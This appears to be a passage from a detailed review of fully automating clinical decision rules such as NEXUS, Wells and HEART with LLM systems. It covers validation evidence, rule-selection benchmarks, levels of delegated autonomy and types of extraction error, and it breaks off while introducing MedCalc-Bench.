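# Full automation of clinical decision rules by AI systems: safety and governance

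## Clinical decision rules and what full automation would change

A clinical decision rule is a published, validated procedure that turns a fixed set of facts about a patient into an estimate of risk or a recommendation. Doctors use rules to decide who needs an X-ray after twisting an ankle, who can go home after chest pain, and who needs an ultrasound for a suspected clot in the leg. Each fact used in a rule, such as age, a laboratory value or tenderness over a bone, is called a finding. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, count a tool as a decision rule if it combines at least three variables from the history, the physical examination or simple tests. *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* adds that a rule quantifies what each finding contributes to a diagnosis, a prognosis or the likely response to treatment.

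Ordinarily, a clinician remembers the rule, examines the patient, works out the result and acts on it. AI systems can now take over much of this. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can choose a rule and extract the findings from the patient's notes. Other software can compute the result and, if the hospital connects it to the ordering system, place the order. Full automation means an AI system does all of this without a clinician approving each case. Its safety depends first on what researchers established when they validated the rule.

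These tools have about a dozen names in the literature, including prediction rule, risk score and prognostic model. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, relay a distinction between assistive rules, which only give a probability, and directive rules, which specify the next step, such as a scan. The distinction matters when software acts on the output, because anyone who automates an assistive rule has to add a threshold for action, which may never have been part of the validation.

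### The NEXUS criteria

A person who has been in a car crash or a bad fall may have injured the cervical spine, the part of the backbone in the neck. Such injuries are rare but dangerous to miss, and in the 1990s American emergency departments X-rayed the neck of nearly everyone who came in with blunt trauma. The National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study, which gave NEXUS its name, tested whether five findings could identify the patients who did not need the X-ray:

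- tenderness along the midline of the neck
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness in one arm
- reduced alertness
- intoxication
- a painful injury elsewhere that might distract the patient from neck pain

If all five findings are absent, the patient has a very low probability of injury and needs no imaging. The rule does not weight the findings or add them into a score, so the clinician orders imaging if any one is present.

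The investigators applied the criteria to 34,069 patients at 21 American centres and published the results as *Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury* (2000). The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Neck injury | No neck injury |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finding present | 810 | 28,950 |
| All five findings absent | 8 | 4,301 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom a test detects, was 99.0% here (810 of 818; 95% confidence interval 98.0% to 99.6%). Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the test identifies as free of it, was 12.9%. The rule therefore misses very few injuries, but it spares only about one patient in eight an X-ray. Of the eight patients it missed, two had an injury that met the study's definition of clinically significant, and one of those two had surgery.

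### How researchers derive and test a rule

Cowley and colleagues describe three main stages. In derivation, researchers record many candidate findings in a group of patients, wait until they know each patient's outcome, and keep the findings that predict it independently of one another. The usual tool is logistic regression, which produces a formula of this kind:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

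Each x is 1 if a finding is present and 0 if it is absent, each b is that finding's weight, estimated from the data, and b₀ sets the risk for a patient with none of the findings. In one rule for nausea and vomiting after surgery, the weights are 1.27 for female sex, 0.78 for opioids after the operation, 0.72 for not smoking, and 0.65 for a history of motion sickness or of nausea after surgery. Developers often round such weights to whole points, which makes the sum easy but the rule somewhat less accurate. They can instead split the patients repeatedly, by one finding at a time, until the groups separate cleanly. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, which clinicians use to decide which ankle injuries to X-ray, was developed this way.

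A rule predicts outcomes better in the patients used to develop it than in other patients. The next stage, external validation, tests the unchanged rule on new patients by comparing its predictions with their outcomes. Statisticians advise including at least 100 patients who have the outcome the rule predicts, and preferably 200. Some rules fail this test. One for detecting serious bacterial infection in feverish children did so badly on new patients that it had no clinical use. Most rules are never externally validated. A systematic review that Cowley and colleagues cite found 101 rules for children, of which 17% had been validated in one setting similar to the original and 8% across varied settings.

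Impact analysis, the last of the three, measures whether care improves when people use the rule. An accurate rule can still fail at this stage if clinicians ignore or misapply it. The Ottawa Ankle Rules reduced X-rays in several large studies, but Stiell and colleagues mention another in which each hospital received only a single lecture on the rules, and they had no effect. Cowley and colleagues arrange the stages as five levels of evidence, running from derivation through narrow and broad validation to narrow and broad impact analysis. On that scale, broad validation is enough to justify confidence in a rule's predictions, but using the rule to decide on treatment requires an impact analysis.

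The top two levels of this ladder require proof that the rule improves *clinicians'* decisions. A rule can therefore hold the highest rating even if there is no evidence about what happens when software applies it without a clinician making the decision.

### What the 99% applies to

NEXUS measured the sensitivity of the five criteria as clinicians at 21 centres applied them to a particular group of patients. All of these patients had an X-ray, so a clinician had already thought the neck worth imaging. Sensitivity has differed in other patients and when the criteria were interpreted differently.

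Age makes a difference. The original study included 2,943 elderly patients, yet Tran, Jeanmonod and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective Validation of Modified NEXUS Cervical Spine Injury Criteria*, noted continuing doubts about using the criteria in old people, and for their own study of older patients who had fallen they changed the definitions of normal mentation and distracting injury. In children the results scatter widely. *Implementation of National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS) Criteria in Pediatrics*, a systematic review, includes one study with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 19.9%, and another, a retrospective study of children aged ten or younger, with a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 96%. Those are practically two different tests under one name. (Even the 100% is soft, since its confidence interval reaches down to 87.8%.)

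The definitions of the findings matter at least as much. Stiell and colleagues had 394 physicians at nine Canadian hospitals apply NEXUS to 8,283 alert and stable trauma patients. In the main analysis, its sensitivity was 90.7% and its specificity 36.8%. In 142 cases a second physician assessed the same patient, and the two physicians' readings of the rule agreed with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A related Canadian protocol, *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*, reports that clinicians there found "intoxication" and "distracting injury" hard to judge reproducibly.

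These Canadian figures need careful interpretation. The researchers had devised the competing Canadian C-Spine Rule, and the comparison left out 845 patients whose neck movement physicians had not tested, a test the Canadian rule requires. Their cohort also contained only fully alert patients, so the NEXUS criterion of reduced alertness could identify few injuries. But Canadian doctors may also have been less willing to call a finding present, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Standards for deriving rules address this problem. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* lists clear, standardised definitions of the findings and proof of their reproducibility among the requirements. If two doctors who have examined the same patient often disagree about whether NEXUS clears the neck, the record may not contain a single correct answer for an LLM to find.

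Rules can also work less well when they move between settings. In *Clinical decision rules in primary care*, Heerink, Oudega and colleagues (2023) describe how the Wells rule for clots in the leg veins, which was developed in hospital outpatients, suited general practice less well than a version derived there. They advise clinicians to use a rule only in the settings and patients in which researchers have validated it. A rule's applicability criteria are the conditions, including exclusions, that a patient must meet for the rule to be valid.

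### Rules that take a clinician's judgement as a finding

The NEXUS criteria are meant to describe things an examiner can observe, but some other widely used rules include a clinician's opinion as an input.

The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, is a clear example of a rule that depends on clinical judgment. One of the two heaviest of its seven items, worth 3 points, is the clinician's view that embolism is the most likely diagnosis or at least as likely as any other. A heart rate above 100 adds 1.5 points. In the common two-level version, patients who score above 4 have a CT scan, and the others have a blood test first. If a patient's only other positive item is a fast heart rate, the doctor's opinion determines which test comes first. The score is 1.5 if the doctor thinks pneumonia is more likely, which leads to the blood test, and 4.5 if the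 doctor thinks embolism is as likely as pneumonia, which leads to the scan.

The HEART score estimates the short-term risk of a major cardiac event in patients with chest pain. It assigns 0, 1 or 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage). The clinician scores the history by grading the patient's story as slightly, moderately or highly suspicious. A total of 3 or less counts as low risk, so one step in that grading can determine whether a patient is discharged or tested further. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on automating clinical calculators, identifies this kind of subjective component as a cause of inconsistent scores.

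The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) apply only after a clinician has judged a patient's risk of embolism to be low. Such a patient needs no further tests for embolism if they pass all eight criteria. The same eight results that safely rule out embolism in a low-risk patient are dangerous to rely on in a higher-risk one. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 20%. Among patients with a 5% chance of embolism, about 0.8% of those who pass still have one. Among patients with a 30% chance, the figure is about 6%.

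If a model supplies the opinion, the existing validation no longer applies, even though the model's opinion might well be better than a tired junior doctor's. The 3 points in the Wells score reflect how closely *clinicians'* suspicion matched actual embolism in the patients studied. A model's estimate will have a stronger or weaker relation to the outcome, and its correct weight is unknown until somebody measures it. The estimate may also overlap differently with the other items. A doctor's suspicion already takes the pulse into account to some degree, and regression weights allow for that overlap. If a model's estimate depends more heavily on the recorded pulse, the score would count the pulse twice.

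The model also has to base its judgement on the note, whereas the doctor has seen the patient's colour and watched them breathe. If the note contains a phrase like "low suspicion for embolism", the model can copy it, but then a clinician has made the judgement and the system cannot run without one. If the note contains no such phrase, the model is estimating something that the original study never measured. Cowley and colleagues use the term methodological validation for testing a rule on data gathered by a different method. A Wells score that includes a model's judgement needs at least that, and it is probably more honest to treat it as a new rule.

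### Five steps and three designs

Applying a rule to a patient takes five steps, whoever carries them out:

1. Select: recognise that a rule exists for this problem, and pick it.
2. Check applicability: confirm that the patient meets the rule's conditions and none of its exclusions.
3. Extract: obtain the value of each finding, by examining the patient or from the record.
4. Compute: run the logic or add up the points.
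5. Act: order the scan, withhold it, discharge the patient.

Three designs divide this work differently.

| Step | Fixed calculator | LLM with a coded rule | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Clinician | LLM or search software | LLM |
| Check applicability | Clinician | LLM or code | LLM |
| Extract | Clinician | LLM | LLM |
| Compute | Code | Code | LLM |
| Act | Clinician or connected software | Clinician or connected software | Clinician or connected software |

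Fixed calculators are old and familiar. The website MDCalc offers more than 700, and *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* notes that they have spread into the software of general practices. The same entries always give the same result, but users can mistype the entries or choose the wrong calculator.

With a coded rule, the LLM produces a list of findings and an ordinary program applies the rule to them. Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *CDR-Agent*, built a system of this kind for emergency departments. The main advantage is that a reviewer can check the list against the note. If the list includes "no midline tenderness", the reviewer can look for the sentence that supports it. An LLM working alone may produce a similar list, but nothing guarantees that its recommendation follows from the list or that it has reproduced the rule correctly.

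Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on multiple-choice questions that each required a suitable calculator. GPT-4 alone answered 40.9% correctly, and GPT-4 with a library of coded calculators answered 87.7% correctly. The comparison favoured the library because the researchers had generated the questions from calculators already in it, and models have improved so much since 2024 that the size of the gap is out of date. Two smaller results are still relevant. The system picked the wrong calculator on 62 questions but still answered 26 of them correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct procedure. Annotators also checked 100 of the calculators that GPT-4 had written from published abstracts and judged the computing logic fully correct in 83%, which matters because code runs the same way every time and so repeats its errors.

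### Where full automation begins

None of these designs determines who authorises the action. A hospital can display an LLM's output for a doctor to read, and it can connect a simple calculator directly to the ordering system. Heerink and colleagues describe a Dutch pathway for suspected leg clots in which a raised blood test result leads straight to an ultrasound scan without further action by the general practitioner. This pathway doesn't need AI, because the doctor who requests it has approved the second test in advance.

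*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for classifying such arrangements. The NEXUS examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Level | Name | What it could look like with NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the five criteria |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system fills in the criteria and recommends imaging or no imaging |
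| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order, and a clinician approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system orders or withholds imaging by itself within preset limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages imaging and follow-up over time and adapts its plan |

Full automation begins at A3. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Below it, a person gives explicit and informed authorisation for each case before anything happens, while above it the system may act without that authorisation. Utah has already authorised AI prescribing in a pilot of prescription renewals. Fully automating a fixed rule like NEXUS would mean operating at A3, and a workable system would also need to escalate cases that fall outside its limits to a clinician.

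The level applies to a task and its action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for CT scans and at A3 for routine blood tests. Rule-out instruments are easy to misclassify because the risky action is an omission. For example, software might alert a doctor only when NEXUS indicates imaging. If the department comes to rely on the alerts, nobody approves the decision *not* to image the other patients, so the system is working at A3 for them, even though it appears only to give advice.

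The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that their examples do not show that any system is reliable. They add that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task, and that others still have to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way. A related paper, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, assigns tasks to tiers partly by how much they depend on a physician's judgement of context. By that standard, the age component of the HEART score is easy to delegate and the history component is hard.

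### The case for automation, and the main worry

The main argument for automating rules is that clinicians use them too little. Xiang and colleagues put the number of rules at over 700, far more than anyone can remember. Heerink and colleagues cite a finding that half of physicians use none, and they report that general practitioners often apply even the well-supported rule for leg clots incorrectly, or to only some of the patients who qualify. Lack of time is a large part of the reason, since a typical consultation covers three problems and eight decisions, whereas software can apply rules without tiring over a shift. Automation might also help patients who cannot get a consultation. An emergency physician argued in the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care. The writer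 has joined a company that sells such care, but long waits and missed refills are real problems. The case is weaker in assuming that more use of rules means better care. Clinicians neglect some rules because the rules do not outperform their own judgement, and automation will not improve those rules.

The main worry is that an automated rule keeps the original's reputation without the clinical judgment its accuracy depended on. The 99% sensitivity reported for NEXUS describes five criteria applied by clinicians who examined each patient's neck and decided what counted as a distracting injury. If software extracts the criteria from a note instead, that figure no longer describes the system, though the output may still carry the NEXUS name. Errors would also reach beyond one doctor's patients, because a fault in an extraction model recurs in every hospital that runs it. Above the delegation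 boundary, no clinician looks at the case before the decision takes effect. The usual statistics would give little warning. If faulty extraction lowered the sensitivity of NEXUS from 99% to 95% in a group like the original one, the rule would miss about 41 injuries instead of 8, but the share of patients sent for imaging would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

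## Choosing the rule and checking that it fits the patient

Before an automated system applies a rule, it has to pick one that suits the patient's problem and check that the patient meets the rule's applicability criteria. Researchers have measured how well systems pick rules far more often than how well they check applicability. CDR-Agent, the emergency department system that Xiang and colleagues built, picks the rule and checks applicability in separate steps.

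### How CDR-Agent selects a rule

On clinicians' advice, Xiang and colleagues chose 15 rules for injured patients and rewrote each one by hand as a short program. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned the programs into plain-text descriptions, which a clinician inspected. The system then processes a new note in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts the note and each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model does this for every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results.
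2. The system compares the note's embedding **a** with each description's embedding **b** by cosine similarity, cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|). The closer the score is to 1, the more alike the two texts are.
3. It fits a normal curve to the note's 15 scores and selects any rule whose score is unusually high for that note. If no score stands out, the system concludes that no rule applies.
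4. An LLM extracts the findings that the selected rules need, and the system then applies each rule's exclusion criteria. For example, it drops the rules from PECARN, an American research network for children's emergency care, if the patient is an adult.

Step 3 uses a relative threshold because scores are generally higher for some notes than for others, so a fixed cut-off would not work. Selection takes about half a second and needs no LLM, and adding rules to the list doesn't make any prompt longer.

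The relative threshold can also select a rule when none applies. Xiang and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05 in a one-sided test, so the method selects a rule if its score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the note's average. If none of the 15 rules applies and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least one still passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Real scores aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the method will often propose a rule for a patient who needs none. The threshold also prevents more than four of the 15 rules from passing in the basic design, since every high score raises the average and the standard deviation.

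### Why similar wording is only a proxy

Cosine similarity measures whether a note and a description are about the same subject. Whether a rule applies usually depends on a few facts, such as the patient's age, the time since the injury, or whether the injury was blunt or penetrating. Notes about a 30-year-old man and a 10-year-old boy who each fell on their head will have similar embeddings, though a children's rule is valid only for the boy. Two rules for the same injury will also have similar descriptions even if their exclusions differ. Because the model averages over the whole text, one decisive word has little weight in a long note.

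The method also depends on vocabulary. When Xiang and colleagues added synonyms and abbreviations to the descriptions, such as "DRF" for a distal radial fracture, exact matches on their harder test set rose by 4%.

A worked example in *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that similarity search can fail to rank the right tool near the top. A doctor asks which tools to use to assess stroke risk, neurological deficits and recovery in a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The right tool for stroke risk is a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc. The system ran four similarity searches with differently worded queries. None ranked the score in the top five, and one ranked a depression questionnaire first. The system still found the score because it kept 32 candidates and gave them to an LLM, which selected it.

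Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *MeNTi*, measured the same effect on 100 patient cases for which physicians had chosen the right calculator. The best of three text-matching methods picked it in 39% of cases, and the other two in 0% and 2%. When an LLM also compared the case with descriptions of the candidates, the right calculator was picked in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4o reached the same 86% without the search step, so the search added little with only 44 medical calculators to choose from.

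CDR-Agent's exclusion step is supposed to catch mismatches that the similarity step misses, but it can use only facts that the note contains and the LLM extracts. If the note omits the patient's age, an age limit won't exclude the patient unless the designers have specified how to handle a missing age.

### CDR-Agent's results on two sets of notes

Xiang and colleagues built their first test set from the tabulated records of 400 children in PECARN studies, half with possible brain injuries and half with possible abdominal injuries. They used templates and GPT-4o to turn the records into short notes, each with one correct rule and no missing findings. Their second set, CDR-Bench, contains 144 notes from public data sets, and emergency physicians labelled each note with the applicable rules. Xiang and colleagues call these real-world notes, though 47 of them come from MedQA, a collection of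 medical exam questions.

The comparison system was GPT-4o, which received the note and all 15 rules at once. Exact match is the share of notes for which the system selects exactly the labelled rules. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of selected rules that are correct and recall R is the share of correct rules that the system selects.

| | 400 synthetic notes | 144 notes from public data sets |
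|---|---|---|
| Exact match, CDR-Agent | 0.983 | 0.513 |
| Exact match, GPT-4o alone | 0.420 | 0.426 |
| F1, CDR-Agent | 0.994 | 0.592 |
| F1, GPT-4o alone | 0.735 | 0.608 |

The synthetic notes suited CDR-Agent's method. Their content came from the data behind the PECARN rules, so each note probably shared much of its vocabulary with the description of its rule. The public notes are more than twice as long on average, contain irrelevant detail, and call for an average of 2.83 rules when any rule applies. On these notes, CDR-Agent's exact match fell by almost half, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The near-perfect score on synthetic notes is therefore weak evidence of how CDR-Agent would perform on ordinary hospital notes. On the public notes, it still led GPT-4o by nine points in exact match, or about a dozen notes, but its F1 was slightly lower.

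Even the score of 0.513 is less impressive than it appears, because no rule applied in 36.8% of the 144 notes. A program that always answered "no rule applies" would have scored about 0.37. Xiang and colleagues also selected notes that contained words such as "fracture" or "injury". Among all emergency department patients, the share for whom none of these 15 rules applies would be much higher, and a program could wrongly apply a rule to any of those patients. The published results don't report performance separately for the notes where no rule applied.

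The labels are uncertain. Two clinicians labelled each note independently and agreed about 80% of the time on average, and a more senior colleague settled the disagreements. The researchers kept every clinician's labels and counted the system as correct if it matched any of them. This standard is fair for a tool that makes suggestions, since a reasonable doctor might have made the same choice, but it is too lenient for a system that acts alone, because a match counts even when the senior colleague overruled that label.

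These selection scores also don't measure how well the exclusion check works. Xiang and colleagues note that changing the LLM has no effect on selection, because selection doesn't use one. The exclusion criteria, however, depend on findings that the LLM extracts.

### Other systems, and people

Jin and colleagues combined the two approaches in AgentMD. A search model retrieves the ten most relevant calculators from a library of 2,164, and an LLM instructed to consider eligibility then chooses among them.

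Wan, Jin and colleagues tested the choice of calculator on its own in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (2024). They took published case reports in which doctors had used one of 35 popular calculators, deleted the text from the point where the calculator appeared, and asked which calculator to use. Each question had five options, the last being "none of the above", which was correct in a fifth of the questions. A medical student and a first-year resident answered 100 of the questions without reference material.

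Two studies from 2026 use tasks that are closer to real requests. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with access to a database of patient records on 118 tasks in which a clinician describes a goal, such as judging the risk of a patient with chest pain, without naming a calculator. MedCalc-Pro contains 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. The request names a single calculator in 1,048 cases and describes a goal that requires several in 1,158. In the remaining 62, the calculators are nested, meaning that the result of one is an input to another.

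| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Pick one calculator for an exam-style question | GPT-4 82.3%, search alone 72.3%, GPT-3.5 66.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | Pick one of five options | o1 66.0%, trainees 90.0% and 69.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues (MedMCP-Calc) | Find every calculator the task requires | Claude Opus 4.5 66.7%, GPT-5 59.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 54.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Calculator named in the request | Best F1 99.6% |
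| Zhao and colleagues | Several calculators, not named | Best F1 60.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nested calculators | Best F1 87.2% |

The results in the top two rows are out of date, since AgentMD used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1 dates from 2024. Still, AgentMD with GPT-3.5 did worse than the search model on its own, so adding a weak LLM to the selection step can make it worse. The two trainees gave the same answer to only 69 of the 100 questions, so "as good as a junior doctor" is a loose standard for this task. Wan and colleagues found that about half of the better models' errors came from misreading the case, and only 7% from gaps in knowledge about how a calculator works. Some errors concerned timing. For instance, GPT-4o could rule out calculating an organ failure score because the patient already had one, although doctors repeat such scores as the patient's condition changes.

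Of the four studies, MedMCP-Calc tested the strongest models, and none of them found more than about two thirds of the required calculators. The measure is lenient in that it doesn't penalise models for selecting extra calculators. However, a model could lose points for choosing a reasonable alternative to the reference sequence, which GPT-5 drafted and people reviewed. Part of the shortfall comes from a lack of training on such tasks. After Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model to plan them and use the tools, its selection score rose from 20% to 57%.

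In MedCalc-Pro, the drop from 99.6% to 60.0% has two possible causes, because the harder cases require more calculators and also don't name them. The labels are also not fully reliable. For most of these cases, the researchers merged questions about the same patient from an earlier data set, MedCalc-Bench, so choosing a suitable calculator counts as an error if none of those questions involved it.

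Both 2026 studies tested only models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models in MedMCP-Calc were from late 2025, and MedCalc-Pro used GPT-5-mini and open models. Current models probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. Some of the difficulty lies in the task itself, since clinicians also disagree about the answers.

### What a wrong selection looks like

When software applies a valid rule to a patient the rule excludes, the result looks like any other because the arithmetic is correct and the rule's name is familiar. Jin and colleagues are among the few who have measured how often this happens. They ran AgentMD with 16 common emergency calculators on 698 notes from Yale, and physicians reviewed the five patients with the most severe results for each calculator. The physicians judged 80.6% of these patients eligible, 10.6% ineligible, and the rest partly eligible. Because the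 review covered only the most severe results, it would have missed patients wrongly classed as low risk, which are the errors that matter most for rules like NEXUS.

A better check needs a full list of exclusions, which AgentMD may have lacked, because it wrote its calculators from paper abstracts. It also needs a third answer for each criterion, besides "eligible" and "excluded", for when the record doesn't settle the question. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), a paper on matching patients to trials, distinguishes such cases from criteria that the patient clearly fails. In its example, the criterion requires a symptom to have lasted a minimum time, but the note mentions the symptom without giving its duration. With the third answer, an unattended system can escalate these cases to a clinician instead of having to guess.

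*Two rules that disagree* are easier to notice, at least if a person reads the output. For example, an alert 70-year-old who has fallen and has none of the five NEXUS findings needs no imaging under NEXUS, but the Canadian C-Spine Rule calls for imaging in anyone aged 65 or over. CDR-Agent lists the results of all the selected rules together, which leaves a doctor to resolve the conflict. An unattended system needs a policy for resolving it, and any such policy creates a new rule. A system that orders imaging whenever either rule calls for it will miss no more injuries than the more sensitive rule, but will scan at least as many uninjured patients as the less specific one. Conflicts could be common with open selection, since AgentMD applied an average of 4.6 calculators per patient to a set of hospital admission notes.

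An outdated version of a rule gives a plausible number that was once correct. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench against current guidelines and flagged 16 for problems with their version, use or coefficients. Current guidelines had replaced four of them, yet the benchmark still scores the old results as correct. Models are unlikely to discover such changes by themselves. In MedMCP-Calc they could search the web for current definitions, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so about once in every 12 tasks and GPT-5 once in four. The code for a current rule can also be faulty. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents over 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's calculators, including typing errors that silently set parts of a score to zero. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues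 recommend that every calculator take the source and version of its formula as an explicit input, which would at least let an auditor find the affected patients later.

If *no rule fits* and the system applies one anyway, the only sign is an extra result, which most of these benchmarks penalise lightly or not at all. The opposite error, missing a rule that does apply, leaves no result to review. In MedCalc-Pro's cases with several calculators, missed and wrong selections far outnumbered superfluous ones. The error table lists 321 calculators that the search failed to retrieve and 460 selection errors, against 102 unnecessary selections. (The text describes a review of only 50 cases, so the proportions are safer to use than the counts.)

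### Open selection or a fixed trigger

Open selection can find a useful rule that the doctor has never heard of. Selection by similarity alone is fast and makes it easy to add rules, but it is the weakest at judging fit. An LLM that reads the candidate rules can consider age, timing and context, and can give reasons that a reviewer can check, but it is slower. MedCalc-Pro's full process, including the calculation, took an average of 37 seconds per case.

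A hospital could instead attach one rule to one fixed event, such as running NEXUS whenever a clinician orders a neck X-ray for an adult with blunt trauma. No model chooses the rule, so the selection errors measured in these studies cannot occur. The hospital can write the exclusions into code, record the version, and count how many eligible patients the rule was applied to. As in the original NEXUS study, every patient would already have had an X-ray ordered. Running the rule for every trauma patient would apply it to a different population, with fewer injuries and probably different findings in the notes.

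None of the studies above tested a fixed trigger. The closest evidence is MedCalc-Pro's 99.6% for requests that name the calculator, which depended on a search step that narrowed the options. When Zhao and colleagues removed that step and let the LLM choose from all 77 calculators, F1 fell to 79.7%, even though the request still named the calculator. If the hospital already knows which rule it wants, ordinary code should link the trigger to it. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, supports the general approach, arguing that risk calculators and eligibility checks suit constrained workflows better than open-ended diagnosis does.

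A fixed trigger fires wrongly if the triage code or order behind it is incorrect, and it misses patients whose problem was recorded under another heading. Each additional rule needs its own trigger, exclusions and tests, and two triggers for the same injury bring back the problem of conflicting results. Fixed triggers also do little to bring neglected rules into use.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues suggest using a verified calculator library where one exists, code written by the model where it doesn't, and an explicit refusal where neither is trustworthy. Given correct inputs, their library of 22 calculators was right in all 440 cases it covered, and it declined the other 660. Code written by the model is hard to justify for a rule that acts without review, because nobody would have checked the code before it affected a patient. Action without review would then be limited to a short list of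 verified rules with fixed triggers, and all other patients would be escalated. Open selection fits better at the advisory levels, where a doctor can ignore a poor suggestion and a hospital can learn which rules come up often enough to justify a fixed trigger.

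## Reading the findings out of the record

Once a system has chosen a rule, it needs a value for each finding. Some values are in structured fields, the labelled database entries for date of birth, laboratory results, vital signs and similar data, and ordinary code can copy them. The rest are in free text, such as admission notes and discharge letters, where a doctor might write "denies neck pain, moving all four limbs". LLMs have made it practical to extract findings from free text, but in the newest systems this step still causes more wrong answers than the calculation does.

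### From a note to a list of inputs

Designers begin with a schema, which lists each of the rule's inputs with its type, permitted units and permitted categories. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 328 fields to cover 55 calculators in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. The LLM receives the schema and the note, and returns a value for every field in a fixed format that a program can read.

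*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) adds several safeguards to this process. The LLM labels each finding as present, absent or unknown. It also gives the value, the unit, its confidence, and the shortest exact quotation from the note that supports the answer. Code then searches the note for the quotation and changes the finding to "unknown" if the words aren't there. Code also converts the units and rejects implausible values. The quotation check catches invented evidence, but a real sentence about last year's visit would still pass.

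The LLM also needs the rule's own definition of each finding. HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, gives a point for hypertension only if the systolic blood pressure is above 160. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled, because the models relied on the general meaning of "hypertension". The researchers therefore wrote detailed definitions into the prompts and asked about each finding separately. For diabetes, they told the model to check the latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several weeks, even if the letter never mentioned the diagnosis.

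Writing such definitions still takes human work. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which extracted data from a large collection of hospital discharge summaries, found that current models could interpret medical abbreviations without being given their meanings. But using an LLM to help design the schema automatically produced unsatisfactory results.

### Types of extraction error

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) classifies the mistakes that LLMs make in medical calculations. The examples below come from that paper, except the one for negation.

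| Error | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | The heart rate is 76, and the system records 176 |
| Wrong date | The system uses yesterday's creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) instead of today's |
| Wrong unit | A creatinine of 134 µmol/L, which is about 1.5 mg/dL, goes into the formula as 134 mg/dL |
| Missed negation | The note says "no midline tenderness", and the system records tenderness |
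| Misjudged severity | The note mentions "trace ascites", a little fluid in the abdomen, and the system records no ascites |
| Missing variable | The note doesn't give the patient's weight, and the calculation goes ahead anyway |

Simple checks catch some of these errors. A plausibility limit would reject a creatinine of 134 mg/dL, which no patient has, but it would accept a heart rate of 176, which is possible. Code can compare dates if the value comes with one, but has no comparable test for negation or severity.

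Models also differ in the kinds of errors they make. In Vera Zúñiga's tests, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 17% of the findings the notes explicitly described as absent, but it marked them as unknown, so the system could still ask a clinician. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes recorded a finding as absent when the note didn't mention it. This happened only about twice in every 100 cases, but it is the more dangerous error because nothing prompts anyone to ask.

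For some findings, it isn't clear what the correct extraction is. Zhong and colleagues describe a 47-year-old man with chest pain, diabetes and high blood pressure who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Their system didn't count high cholesterol as a risk factor and gave him a HEART score of 4. The benchmark's answer was 5, with high cholesterol inferred from the drug. But doctors also prescribe statins to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal. Vera Zúñiga accepted both "present" and "unknown" when only a medication suggested a condition, which seems the better policy. A hospital that automates HEART has to decide in advance whether a statin prescription counts as evidence of high cholesterol, since its doctors probably don't all treat it the same way.

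### MedCalc-Bench and step-by-step grading

Most published accuracy figures for this kind of work come from MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 benchmark built on 55 calculators from the MDCalc website. Each of the 1,047 questions in its original test set describes a patient, often from a published case report, and asks for a particular score or value. To count as correct, an answer must be within 5% of the reference answer for an equation and match it exactly for a points-based score.

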